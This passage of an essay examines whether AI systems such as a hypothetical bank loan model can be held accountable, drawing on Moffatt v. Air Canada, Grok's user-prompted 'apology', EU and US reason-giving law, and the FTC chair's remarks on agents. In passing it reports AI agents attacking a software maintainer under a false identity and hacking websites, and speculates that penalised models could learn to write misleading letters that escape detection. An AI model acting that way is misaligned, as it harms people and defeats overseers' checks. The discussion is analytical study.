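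In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen and colleagues compare this position to being a company director. Someone who understood the bank's business better than its whole board still could not sign on its behalf, because a person becomes a director only under the rules of an institution that grants that status. If the comparison holds, Marchettoni's condition is incomplete, because a system that can play the game of reasons also needs others to accept it as a participant and hold it to what it says.

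Since people grant the status, they might decide to grant it to a machine. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that accountability lies irreducibly on the human side. The narrower conclusion that no improvement in capability will by itself make a system answerable is better supported. Granting the status is not enough by itself either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government of Albania has claimed to have appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement, as part of its efforts against corruption. Ministers are a standard example of people who must answer to a parliament. If members of parliament asked this one about a suspicious contract, it could produce a reply, but the title alone would not mean that anyone could lose office over a bad reply.

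### Promises that nobody made

People talk to chatbots as though the chatbots owed them something. Löhr starts from this habit in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Assertions and promises create obligations to particular people. If I tell you that the bank opens on Sundays, I am answerable to you for whether it does, and if it doesn't, you can complain in a way that a stranger cannot.

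Löhr imagines a future household assistant, Alexa 2.0, which the manufacturer says will adapt to its owner over about a year. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. The assistant might then apologize and promise to do better. Several philosophers hold that such a promise belongs to the people or the company behind the system. Löhr accepts this for simpler cases, such as when a customer orders chocolate through Alexa and Amazon owes them the chocolate. But in the oven case, he thinks the company can fairly reply that the device is not defective and is still learning. The company is then not responsible for the promise, and the assistant seems incapable of being responsible for it. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

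It leads him to a dilemma. Either we broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, or we conclude that chatbots do not really speak, in which case we have no words for what they are doing. He prefers to broaden the notion.

The second option is less drastic than he makes it sound. Drivers say that the satnav told them to turn left, but they don't hold it answerable when the road is closed. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* discusses one position in between, which treats the outputs of language models as simulations of assertion, or "degenerate speech acts", meaning communication that resembles speech but lacks the speaker's commitments. We could use this category to describe chatbots without giving them obligations.

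The gap also depends on the company being able to disown the particular statement. That is somewhat plausible for a cheap assistant that is learning its owner's habits, but much less plausible for a bank that refuses a loan and gives a false reason. If we broadened responsibility, the applicant could say that the model itself had wronged her, but she would still need that claim to have some consequence.

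### The machine before a forum

Kun's chapter comes closest to treating an AI system as an actor in Bovens's sense. Kun presents accountability as a chain of stages that starts when a user delegates a task to an AI agent, follows Bovens's steps with the agent as the actor, and ends with an update to the agent.

In Kun's main example of accountability working well, however, a company takes the agent's place. Auditors examined whether pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with an algorithm, properly tested its models for discrimination. Its employees helped the auditors understand the code. The sanction was publishing the results, which could have embarrassed the company but not the algorithm. Elsewhere, Kun writes of putting questions about the AI to "a responsible party". So the chapter describes well how a forum can hold a company to account for its system, but gives little reason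 to think that the system could take the company's place.

Kun distinguishes the sanction from the update, though he allows that an update may sometimes be part of a sanction. The two are usually easy to tell apart when a person or a company is being held to account, but almost anything one can do to a model after a bad decision looks like an update.

### Sanction or repair

A sanction differs from a repair in that it responds to a judgment that the actor did wrong. It also imposes a burden that the actor could have foreseen and tried to avoid. A garage that replaces a car's worn brakes after an accident is repairing the car, not punishing it. Suppose a regulator finds that the loan model has been sending misleading letters. The regulator could issue any of three obvious orders.

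It could order the bank to retrain the model. This would change the model's behavior, as we hope punishment will change a person's. But when punishment works, a person reforms partly by understanding what was wrong. Retraining is in effect a repair, because it works whether or not the model represents its earlier conduct as wrong, and the bank would use the same procedure on a blameless model after a change in interest rates.

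The bank could be ordered to shut the model down. Banks also shut models down when a cheaper one comes out, so this is not necessarily as severe as it sounds. A shutdown protects future applicants whether or not it harms the model, and it harms the model only if the model has something at stake in continuing to run.

Or it could take away some of the model's permissions, so that the model could recommend refusals but no longer decide them. This looks the most like a sanction, because banks restrict the lending authority of careless officers in a similar way. A regulator could also match the restriction to the seriousness of the case and reverse it if the model's record improved. Leibo and colleagues cite the economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that institutions with a range of sanctions, from mild to severe, were more likely to manage shared resources well. Still, the resemblance doesn't show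 that the model is being sanctioned, since a bank might also stop relying on a scanner that misreads forms.

All three measures raise the same doubt, which Butlin and Viebahn state in a passage that Löhr quotes. They suggest that losing credibility is a sanction on someone who makes assertions only if the audience keeps track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and the loss is bad for the speaker. Engineers could build a system that meets the first two conditions. Butlin and Viebahn think the chatbots they discuss fail the third because these systems have no interests, so nothing can be bad for them.

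Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, would say this question makes no practical difference. They report Salib and Goldstein's argument that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, while those with property can be deterred by the threat of losing it. A loan agent trained to keep its account in credit would change its behaviour to avoid fines, whether or not being poor was bad for it. I think this is a good reply if the purpose of the sanction is deterrence, since fines can also deter corporations, which have no feelings.

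But an agent that loses money whenever someone catches a misleading letter could learn either to write true letters or to write misleading ones that nobody catches. Something similar happened when researchers rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless. People also respond to penalties this way, so this does not show that machines cannot be sanctioned. However, a regulator would have to check the letters by rerunning applications rather than rely on fines to make them true.

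It also matters where the agent's money comes from. Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version of the *peculium*, a fund that Roman slave owners could set aside for a slave's business dealings. The owner's liability was limited to the fund. AI agents would instead have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they cause. Suppose the bank gives its loan model $50,000 on these terms, and the model's misleading letters cost applicants $2 million. If the law capped the bank's liability as Roman law did, the model would be bankrupt and the bank would keep the profits from the loans. Making the model more answerable could therefore leave the applicants with less compensation.

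### Copies and replacements

No one can sanction a model unless there is a fact about which model it is. The bank may run twenty identical copies at once. Next month it may replace them all with a new version under the old name, or keep the same version and rewrite its instructions. If the regulator bans "the model" that wrote to the applicant, the ban could cover the copy that handled her file, every copy with the same parameters, or whatever the bank currently calls its loan assistant. Banning only the copy that handled her file would be pointless, and banning whatever currently has the name might punish a system that had nothing to do with her.

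Leibo and colleagues worry that an agent could evade a sanction by cloning itself and acquiring new credentials, much as the owners of a failed business sometimes start a "phoenix company" to escape its debts. People find this hard to do because they cannot easily change their bodies or replace everyone who knows them. Leibo and colleagues want institutions to make it hard for AI systems too, for instance by requiring certain systems to register as legal persons. They concentrate on agents that run for a long time and remember past interactions, which are easier to identify than a model that starts afresh with every application.

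Registration could settle which actor a sanction applies to. A company keeps its registration while its staff, offices and products all change, and the law could likewise make a ban follow a registered AI agent through every update. But answerability requires more than a lasting registration. The applicant was told that eight months is too short, and she wants the same standard to apply to the next person. If the bank installs a new version that can't access the reasons the old one gave, the registered agent will still be formally bound by those reasons, but only the bank will be able to ensure that it follows them.

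### What corporations have

Corporations are artificial but answerable, so being artificial cannot in itself rule out answerability. Leibo and colleagues explain that under maritime law, a court can also arrest a ship and hear a case against it, because the owners are often abroad or hidden behind other companies. Courts can do this without anyone believing that ships are conscious.

| | Corporation | Ship | Loan model |
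|---|---|---|---|
| Something to lose | Its own money and property | The ship itself and its cargo | Nothing of its own |
| Legal standing | Can sue and be sued | A court can hear a case against it | Cannot be sued |
| Continuing identity | Registration | One physical hull | The bank can copy, alter or replace it |
| People to speak for it | Directors and appointed agents | Owners, if they appear in court | Nobody appointed to do so |
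| Explanations | From its people | None | On request, in any number |

The ship can bear consequences without being answerable. A court may sell it to pay for the damage it did, but does not ask it for an explanation. The loan model can keep explaining indefinitely, but it has nothing to lose. Giving the model the ship's legal position might seem to create an actor that can both explain itself and bear consequences, and the proposals for AI legal standing amount to something like this.

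The fourth row makes me doubt it. A fine affects a corporation partly because shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs. When a court questions a corporation, a director or lawyer has to find out what happened, decide what to admit, and get the company to act on what they have said. One can argue that a corporation answers largely through its records and procedures, since its commitments outlast the people who made them. An AI agent with good records might then be able to answer in the same way. But a corporation whose officers had all resigned could not answer anyone until somebody appointed new ones, however complete its files were.

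Leibo and colleagues consider giving an AI system a guardian, who would manage its affairs as a board manages a company's. The guardian would speak for the system, and the applicant would have a human being to question. But the guardian, rather than the system, would then be answering her.

Their case for standing is stronger when no guardian or owner can be found. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a real incident that comes close to this. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system for autonomous AI agents, attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its contribution. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so the agent was the only identifiable actor. If a court could seize such an agent's funds or have its software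 stopped, victims would have some protection. The applicant, by contrast, knows which bank refused her and where to find it.

### Objections that could lapse

Some of these objections depend on current law. Nguyen and colleagues write that AI systems cannot be sued, punished or made to feel remorse, and that better engineering or regulation cannot change this. They may be right about remorse, but legislators decide who can be sued, and could also let an AI agent own property or require it to register. The example of the $50,000 fund raises doubts about whether they should.

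Other objections depend on how current systems work. A model may fail to retain its concessions, contradict itself between conversations or fail to apply a stated reason to the next case, and engineers can work on each of these problems. Keshet's argument also belongs partly in this group, because Keshet restricts it to models that are trained to predict text and generate it by sampling, and allows that states with meaning for their owner might have a physical basis. The argument therefore might not apply to a different kind of machine.

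Fenoglio's point that capability does not confer standing is conceptual, so no new model will refute it, though an institution might supply the standing. Sparrow and Flenady intend their argument about remorse to be conceptual in a stronger sense. They hold that no amount of behaviour could establish that a machine really feels something rather than pretending to, so on their view neither technical progress nor legislation would help.

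It is less clear that an account needs remorse, which Bovens's definition does not mention. An official who answers every question and accepts the consequences without regret has still given an account, even if those harmed deserved better. If an AI agent one day had assets, a fixed legal identity and a duty to answer, and reliably kept to its reasons, Sparrow and Flenady could still deny that it was morally responsible. It would be harder to deny that a forum had called it to account.

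The bank's loan model has none of these. If the applicant wants someone to defend the eight months, reconsider her nine years in the trade, and pay if the letter misled her, she has to write to the bank.

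## Can an organization answer with an explanation its AI system wrote?

Suppose the applicant does write to the bank, and a lending manager sends a signed reply repeating that her employment history is too short. The language model drafted this reply, as it had drafted the first letter, and the manager read it before signing.

Organizations often answer with words that someone else wrote for them. Ministers read out speeches that civil servants wrote, and chief executives sign letters that their lawyers drafted. It matters very little who wrote the words, because a minister who breaks a promise cannot blame the speechwriter for making it.

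### Making the words one's own

Who had the authority to speak matters much more than who wrote the words. A bank makes a statement when its press officer says at a news conference that it avoids people from the east side of town. It does not make one when a cashier tells friends the same thing at a party, though a court may want to hear about the remark. The organization must also accept the consequences if the statement is false, or if it is a true admission of wrongdoing. Sparrow and Flenady made this point when they argued that a machine's statement can justify a decision only where people take responsibility for it.

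The organization also has to be ready for follow-up questions. A press officer who doesn't know an answer can find out and report back. Without someone to do this, a statement is closer to an advertisement than to an account.

An organization that meets all these conditions for a text its AI system wrote has adopted that text. A forum can also hold an organization responsible for words that it never adopted and would rather disown, as happened to one airline.

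### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. The chatbot's message linked to a page on the same site that said they could not. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within a week and did not get it. The dispute led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

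Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Taken literally, this would also have excused it from liability for what its human staff said. In the decision, the tribunal member described the airline's position as amounting to a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". That phrase is now widely attributed to the airline itself, including in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*

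The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

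No explanation in this dispute came from the chatbot. The closest thing to an account that Moffatt received was a February 2023 e-mail in which an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. It relied on contract terms without producing them, and it offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers inferred from this last omission that such evidence would not have helped the airline.

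Business Law Today cautions that this is not a court decision, but treats the case as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. The loan applicant would also have a harder time than Moffatt, who could put a screenshot of the chatbot's message next to the web page that contradicted it. She has no such page to contradict a claim about what happened inside a model. Moffatt also had to show that he reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money as a result. If the letter led her to stay in a job she disliked, she relied on it, but she would have to prove that the letter was false and then put a monetary value on those years.

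Within its modest limits, *Moffatt* is good authority for the view that a company cannot disown what its system tells customers. It helps little in deciding whether a system's explanation is an adequate answer, because the chatbot in that case was describing the airline's policy rather than explaining a decision of its own.

### An apology on request

Three years later, many newsrooms treated a chatbot's words as a company's answer when nobody at the company had given one. In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were using Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images. After a user demanded an apology, Grok's account posted one. The post expressed deep regret for an image of two young girls, called this "a failure in safeguards", and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

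The Los Angeles Times headline *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* (2026) attributed the apology to the bot, and the article reported that xAI had not responded. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* instead presented the chatbot's replies as an admission by the company, although X had not responded either. User Mag lists many other outlets that quoted Grok as apologizing.

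xAI itself had said almost nothing. The apology "was generated by a user's request, not posted by xAI", as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out. According to User Mag, the company's only official response at that stage was its automatic reply to press e-mails, "Legacy media lies." On 3 January the platform's official safety account finally issued a statement. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that it promised action against illegal content, put the blame on users who prompted Grok to make it, and offered no apology for what Grok could do. Musk took the same line in a remark that Lawfare quotes, warning that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

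According to the chatbot's post, failed safeguards were to blame, but the company blamed its users. Anyone who took the post for the company's position would have gotten it nearly backwards.

Users could also get whatever tone they asked for. The London Economic's *Grok says ‘Meesa so sorry’ for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026) records that when a user asked for the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic *Star Wars* character, Grok's account posted "Meesa so sorry, community!" *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images* describes a defiant "deal with it" post made within a day of the first apology. By Friday the chatbot was telling a user that it did not generate such images of children, according to The Daily Beast. If these had all been company statements, xAI would have apologized, refused to apologize and denied that Grok generated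 such images, all in the same week.

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) argues that no language model ever admits to anything. That may be true, but the complaint about the headlines does not need such a strong claim. If an executive at xAI had checked the apology and published it in the company's name, it would have been the company's apology even though Grok wrote it. xAI had done something similar in 2025, when, according to the Los Angeles Times, it apologized for antisemitic posts by Grok.

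If Air Canada is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, xAI may well be responsible for what Grok posts under the company's brand. A parent might read Grok's post saying that xAI was reviewing the problem, leave a daughter's photographs online, and later find altered copies of them. That parent could complain of having been misled, much as Moffatt did. But the post would then be something else xAI had to account for, and not xAI's own account, because nobody at the company had investigated what went wrong, decided what to admit or undertaken to change anything.

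Governments did not accept it as an answer either. India gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing to stop the images. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, investigated X, received a response from xAI on 9 January and then asked xAI for urgent clarification. In November 2026, two US attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

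### The man with the hammer

Companies are more tempted to blame an AI system when it has acted than when it has only written something. On 25 September 2026, at a Reuters event in Texas, an interviewer asked Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. The FTC is the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Ferguson replied that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he was chairman, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". He also said, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct", according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About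 ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) in the conservative outlet Townhall, which quotes him at greater length.

Ferguson's argument includes a factual claim that companies announce an escape, and audit trails later show that the agents did what someone had told them to do. This fits some incidents better than others. In a statement quoted in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI blames its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI has an interest in that description, as Ferguson would no doubt say. Still, telling a system to solve a hard problem is different from telling it to break into another company, because the system, unlike a hammer, can choose its own methods and targets.

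His conclusion that people must answer for agents can hold without the hammer comparison. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever puts an agent to work is answerable for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. On this view, the bank owes the applicant an answer whether or not anyone there was careless. Saying "we never told it to use postcodes" may reduce the blame but does not remove that obligation.

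US law may not reach as far. The law professor Paul Ohm testified that hacking statutes are poorly suited to agents, since the main one requires a person to access a computer intentionally (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). In October two senators announced a bill that would make the people who build agents and the businesses that run them civilly and criminally liable for the agents' hacking.

The FTC has been putting its questions to people. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that in October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information of more than 50 pages each, then required Anthropic executives to testify. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

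A bank that rents its model is in a more complicated position than a developer. The Business Times article, by the deputy chief executive of Singapore's government technology agency, notes that each company behind an agent controls only part of it. Regulators tend to look first to the deployer. *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) reports that four national regulators say organizations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. Some contracts also place responsibility on the deployer. Dickinson Wright describes a large provider whose updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

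Such a term decides which company pays, at least between the two that signed it, but it doesn't help the bank explain a refusal. If the provider also withholds the model's chain of thought, the bank has accepted full responsibility without most of the information it needs to fulfill it.

### What the signer needs to know

The lending manager who signed the reply bears some responsibility, but it isn't clear how much. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, consider a personnel manager called Herbert. If Herbert rejects April, a Black woman, for a management job because of her race and gender, others can blame him and take legal measures. But if a fully automated system ranks her last on the same grounds, there may be no person who excluded her. The developers might not have been able to foresee it, and companies that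 merely use the system would have little incentive to be careful.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that in many cases a person should make the individual decision, with the system only recommending. But people are responsible only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, so the person deciding needs an explanation of the recommendation. Baum, Mantel and colleagues think the most suitable explanation is one that gives reasons.

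They add that people are responsible for an action under a description. Herbert might be responsible for rejecting April's application but not for discriminating against her. The same could be true of the lending manager, who did refuse the loan. If he had no way of knowing that the postcode was behind the recommendation, he may not be responsible for refusing people because of where they live, and his signature would then not cover the applicant's strongest complaint.

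Their argument relies particularly on cases where the person and the system disagree. Suppose the manager knows that the applicant had to change jobs because her previous employer closed down. If the model's recommendation depends on the job change, he can discount it. If it depends on a missed payment that he overlooked, he should probably reconsider. He cannot tell which situation he is in from the recommendation "refuse" alone.

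Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that explanation tools cannot supply reasons. Some philosophical views hold that a person's reasons are among the states or dispositions behind the action. Graff finds it unclear how anything inside an opaque model could amount to the attitudes this involves, such as regarding a short employment history as counting against a loan. Other views hold that giving someone's reasons means showing the decision in a good light from that person's point of view. This requires saying accurately why the decision seemed right to the decision-maker, and assuming that the decision-maker has recognizable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that opaque models and the tools for explaining them fail these conditions too. In Graff's view, the tools are better understood as providing causes, and describing causes as reasons could lead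 users to expect too much and rely on the systems too heavily.

Graff requires accurate answers, so a language model does not escape the second objection just by answering any number of questions about why it decided as it did. GPT-5.2's stated principle in the trolley problem had the form of a reason explanation but was inaccurate.

Much of this disagreement matters less if the reasons only have to be the manager's. Doctors can treat a blood test result as a reason to prescribe a drug if they know what the test measures and how often it is wrong, even though the test has no reasons of its own. In the same way, "the model would have recommended approval if she had been in the job for twelve months" is a fact about causes, which the manager can weigh and accept or reject as a ground for refusal. Baum, Mantel and colleagues are right that he needs to know what led to the recommendation, and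 he can know it even if Graff is right about the tools.

Graff's objection restricts what the manager can honestly write. He can say that he considered her nine years in the trade, if he did, but he should not say that the bank's system considered them and found them insufficient unless he has better evidence for that than the system's own text.

### Shifting the blame

Giving the applicant an explanation might also change whom people blame. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argued that people may come to see a system that explains its decisions afterwards as a blameworthy agent, which would obscure its developers' responsibility. They also feared that people subject to the decisions would be blamed, because an explanation makes them seem to have more control than they do. For example, "Your employment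 history is too short" suggests that the applicant could have avoided the refusal by staying in a job longer. On this argument, designers could use both the system and the applicant as scapegoats.

Experiments have given this less support than one might expect. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha reported three studies of how people react to harm by AI systems. A system's explainability did not affect how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. Participants did blame designers and users more when they thought the outcome was unfair or harmful. A chatbot that apologizes in the first person could have a different effect. The Grok headlines are only an anecdote, but for several days they focused on the chatbot's apology instead of the company's silence.

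### Two managers

Suppose two managers at the bank sign replies to refused applicants. The first has 90 seconds for each letter, or 320 letters in an eight-hour day. He checks the name, the tone and whether the stated reason is on the bank's list. The second knows what the lending policy says about job changes and why. She has seen what happens when someone reruns the application with a longer employment history or another postcode, and she can overturn the refusal.

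Both signatures commit the bank. If the letter turns out to be false, the first manager's haste will not excuse it, and might be evidence of carelessness. But suppose the applicant writes again to ask why nine years in the trade counted for nothing. The second manager can defend the policy, or concede that it works badly in this case and change the decision. The first manager has accepted responsibility for a letter he cannot defend, so he can only ask the model for another paragraph and sign that too.

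Managers have always signed clerks' letters without reopening every file, and the bank might cite this in its defense. But a manager can ask a clerk whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. Baum, Kiener and colleagues point out that training and conversation build a shared understanding that people can't rely on having with an AI agent, because talking to it may not change how it behaves.

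They also accept that checking every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent. In their example, the head of a research group has an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Beforehand, she sets rules, limits and conditions for referring a message to her. Afterwards, she inspects what happened and revises the rules. A bank could similarly let its model send only letters that cite a written criterion with a definite threshold, and have it refer unusual employment histories to a person. The bank would then be adopting the letters as a class, based on what it had tested. It would have to inspect more than the model's justifications for its choices, because those justifications are what it is supposed to be checking.

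This would be a reasonable way to answer for thousands of routine letters, as long as someone reviews the individual file when an applicant disputes one. Sometimes the reviewer will not be able to find out why the model refused the application. She could tell the applicant so, which would be honest but not much use to the applicant. Or she could decide the application again herself, on grounds she is prepared to defend, and might approve the loan.

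## What do legal duties to give reasons require of machine-written explanations?

Whether the applicant can force the lender to tell her the real reason depends on where she lives and what kind of lender refused her. Lenders in the United States and the European Union have different duties to refused applicants, and a government agency that lends money has further duties that a private bank does not.

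| Source of the duty | Who owes it | To whom | What they must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | The lender | The refused applicant | The specific principal reasons |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The organization in control of the data | The person the decision concerns, on request | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organization using a high-risk system | The person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
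| US administrative law | A federal agency | Those affected and the reviewing court | The grounds on which it acted |
| English administrative law | A public body, where a statute or fairness requires reasons | The person affected | Adequate reasons for the decision |

The duties differ most in how firmly they insist that the stated reason be the real one, and in what happens if it isn't.

### American credit law

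Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending, entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the decision. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason. It must name the actual factor even if the applicant cannot see how that factor, such as the age of a car (the commentary's example), relates to repaying a loan. So a lender breaks the rule if it cites employment history when the actual reason was the applicant's postcode, even if employment history sounds plausible.

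The bank also can't just tick the nearest item on the sample form. Under the regulation's appendix, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would suggest that it had looked at others too.

In another respect, the regulation requires less than the bank's letter contains. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. "Length of employment" would be enough, if true, but the applicant could not tell from that phrase whether the bank had given any weight to her nine years in the trade. In Bovens's terms, the regulation requires the lender to give part of an explanation but no justification.

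The commentary also suggests a way for a lender to find its principal reasons. A traditional scorecard gives each applicant points for every factor. The lender can compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and name the factors where she falls furthest short. In an invented example, she gets 10 points for employment against an average of 35, and 20 for debts against an average of 25. The shortfalls are 25 and 5, so the lender names employment first. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

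A language model that reads an application and writes "refused" does not assign points to the details in it, so the bank would need another way to explain the refusal, such as SHAP scores or rerunning the model with changed details. It would have no scorecard to compare the results with.

The regulation's categories also fit such a model badly. Any method that is not a statistically sound scoring system counts as "judgmental", and the commentary requires reasons for a judgmental decision to relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but here no person made the decision. A court would presumably apply the general accuracy requirement rather than excuse the bank. It would then have to decide what it means for a model to have considered a factor. The model processes every line of the application, so on a loose reading the bank could cite any of them. The requirement to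 give *principal* reasons counts against that reading, because a detail that made no difference to the outcome is hardly a principal reason for it.

### What remains of the regulator's guidance

The CFPB issued two circulars on what these duties meant for lenders using AI, but withdrew both on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records. In the first, reported in May 2022 by ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the bureau told lenders not to use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In the second, from September 2023, it said that in many circumstances lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

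Articles that still cite the circulars as current are therefore out of date, but the accuracy requirement comes from the regulation and its commentary, which the withdrawal did not change. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new Circular 2026-03, from May 2026, with much the same message as the 2022 one. This may be a mistaken reference to Circular 2022-03, but lenders would owe accurate reasons either way.

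The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. None of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the statement of reasons, but one makes an accurate statement more valuable. The amended regulation expressly eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effect on a protected group. Under the regulation, an applicant refused because of her postcode can now rely less on statistics about who lives there, so she has more need to know how the bank's system used her address.

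If she sues and proves a violation, she can recover her actual losses and, in an individual case, up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors, including electronic ones, but the lender has to show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. A bank that only checked that each letter was polite and cited an approved reason would have trouble excusing an unfaithful letter as an electronic error, because that check is hardly designed to catch false reasons. A bank that sends its notices through another company has a separate defence, but only if it gave that company accurate information, which it can't do if it doesn't know the reason itself.

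### The European right to an explanation

An applicant in the European Union would probably start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Lawyers argued for years over whether its phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" entitled people to an explanation of their own case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does.

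The dispute began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and provided a score that showed very good credit. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that this was contrary to the facts. On that view, the explanation was worse than incomplete, because it described an applicant whom the phone company should have accepted.

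The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". If the real assessment differed from the one the agency had described to her, the agency had to explain how the real one produced its result. A rationale that would have justified the decision but was not its actual basis does not meet this test.

An explanation must be concise and intelligible as well as accurate. The Court therefore ruled out simply sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. Several pages of a model's chain of thought would probably fail for the same reason, even if every line were faithful. The explanation has to let people understand which of their personal data went into the decision, and a company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. These requirements help people challenge decisions. Where the GDPR allows a fully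 automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, it gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to put forward a point of view and to contest the result. She can't use those rights effectively if she has been given the wrong reason for the decision.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient, for example, to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation would report the result of the counterfactual test. A letter to the loan applicant might read, "We would have approved your application if you had been in your job for twelve months."

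Such a sentence can be true and still mislead. Suppose she would have got the loan if she had been in the job for twelve months, but also if she had lived across town and had only her present eight months. The bank could report the first result and leave out the second. The Court spoke of variation in the personal data that the system had taken into account, which would seem to include her address, but it did not have to decide whether a company may report only the change that looks most respectable.

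### Checking the explanation

The Vienna court worried that a right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give false ones without anyone finding out. Its expert had proposed that CK receive the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The agency would also provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

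The Court of Justice did not require such a list. When a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also held that EU law ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at risk. The authority or court may therefore be able to check an explanation that the applicant cannot.

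This works less well for a bank whose provider withholds the model's chain of thought. Complexity is no excuse, so a court might expect the bank to run its own tests, or might ask why it chose a system it could not explain, but the judgment does not settle the point.

If the bank violates this right, people can claim compensation in court, and data protection authorities can fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

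The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect the person. This limit exempts fewer lending decisions than it seems to, because of the Court's 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA Holding*. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, producing a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone. The same reasoning seems to cover the manager with 90 seconds for each letter, but would be harder to extend to the manager who understands the file and can overturn the refusal.

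### The AI Act and its disputed date

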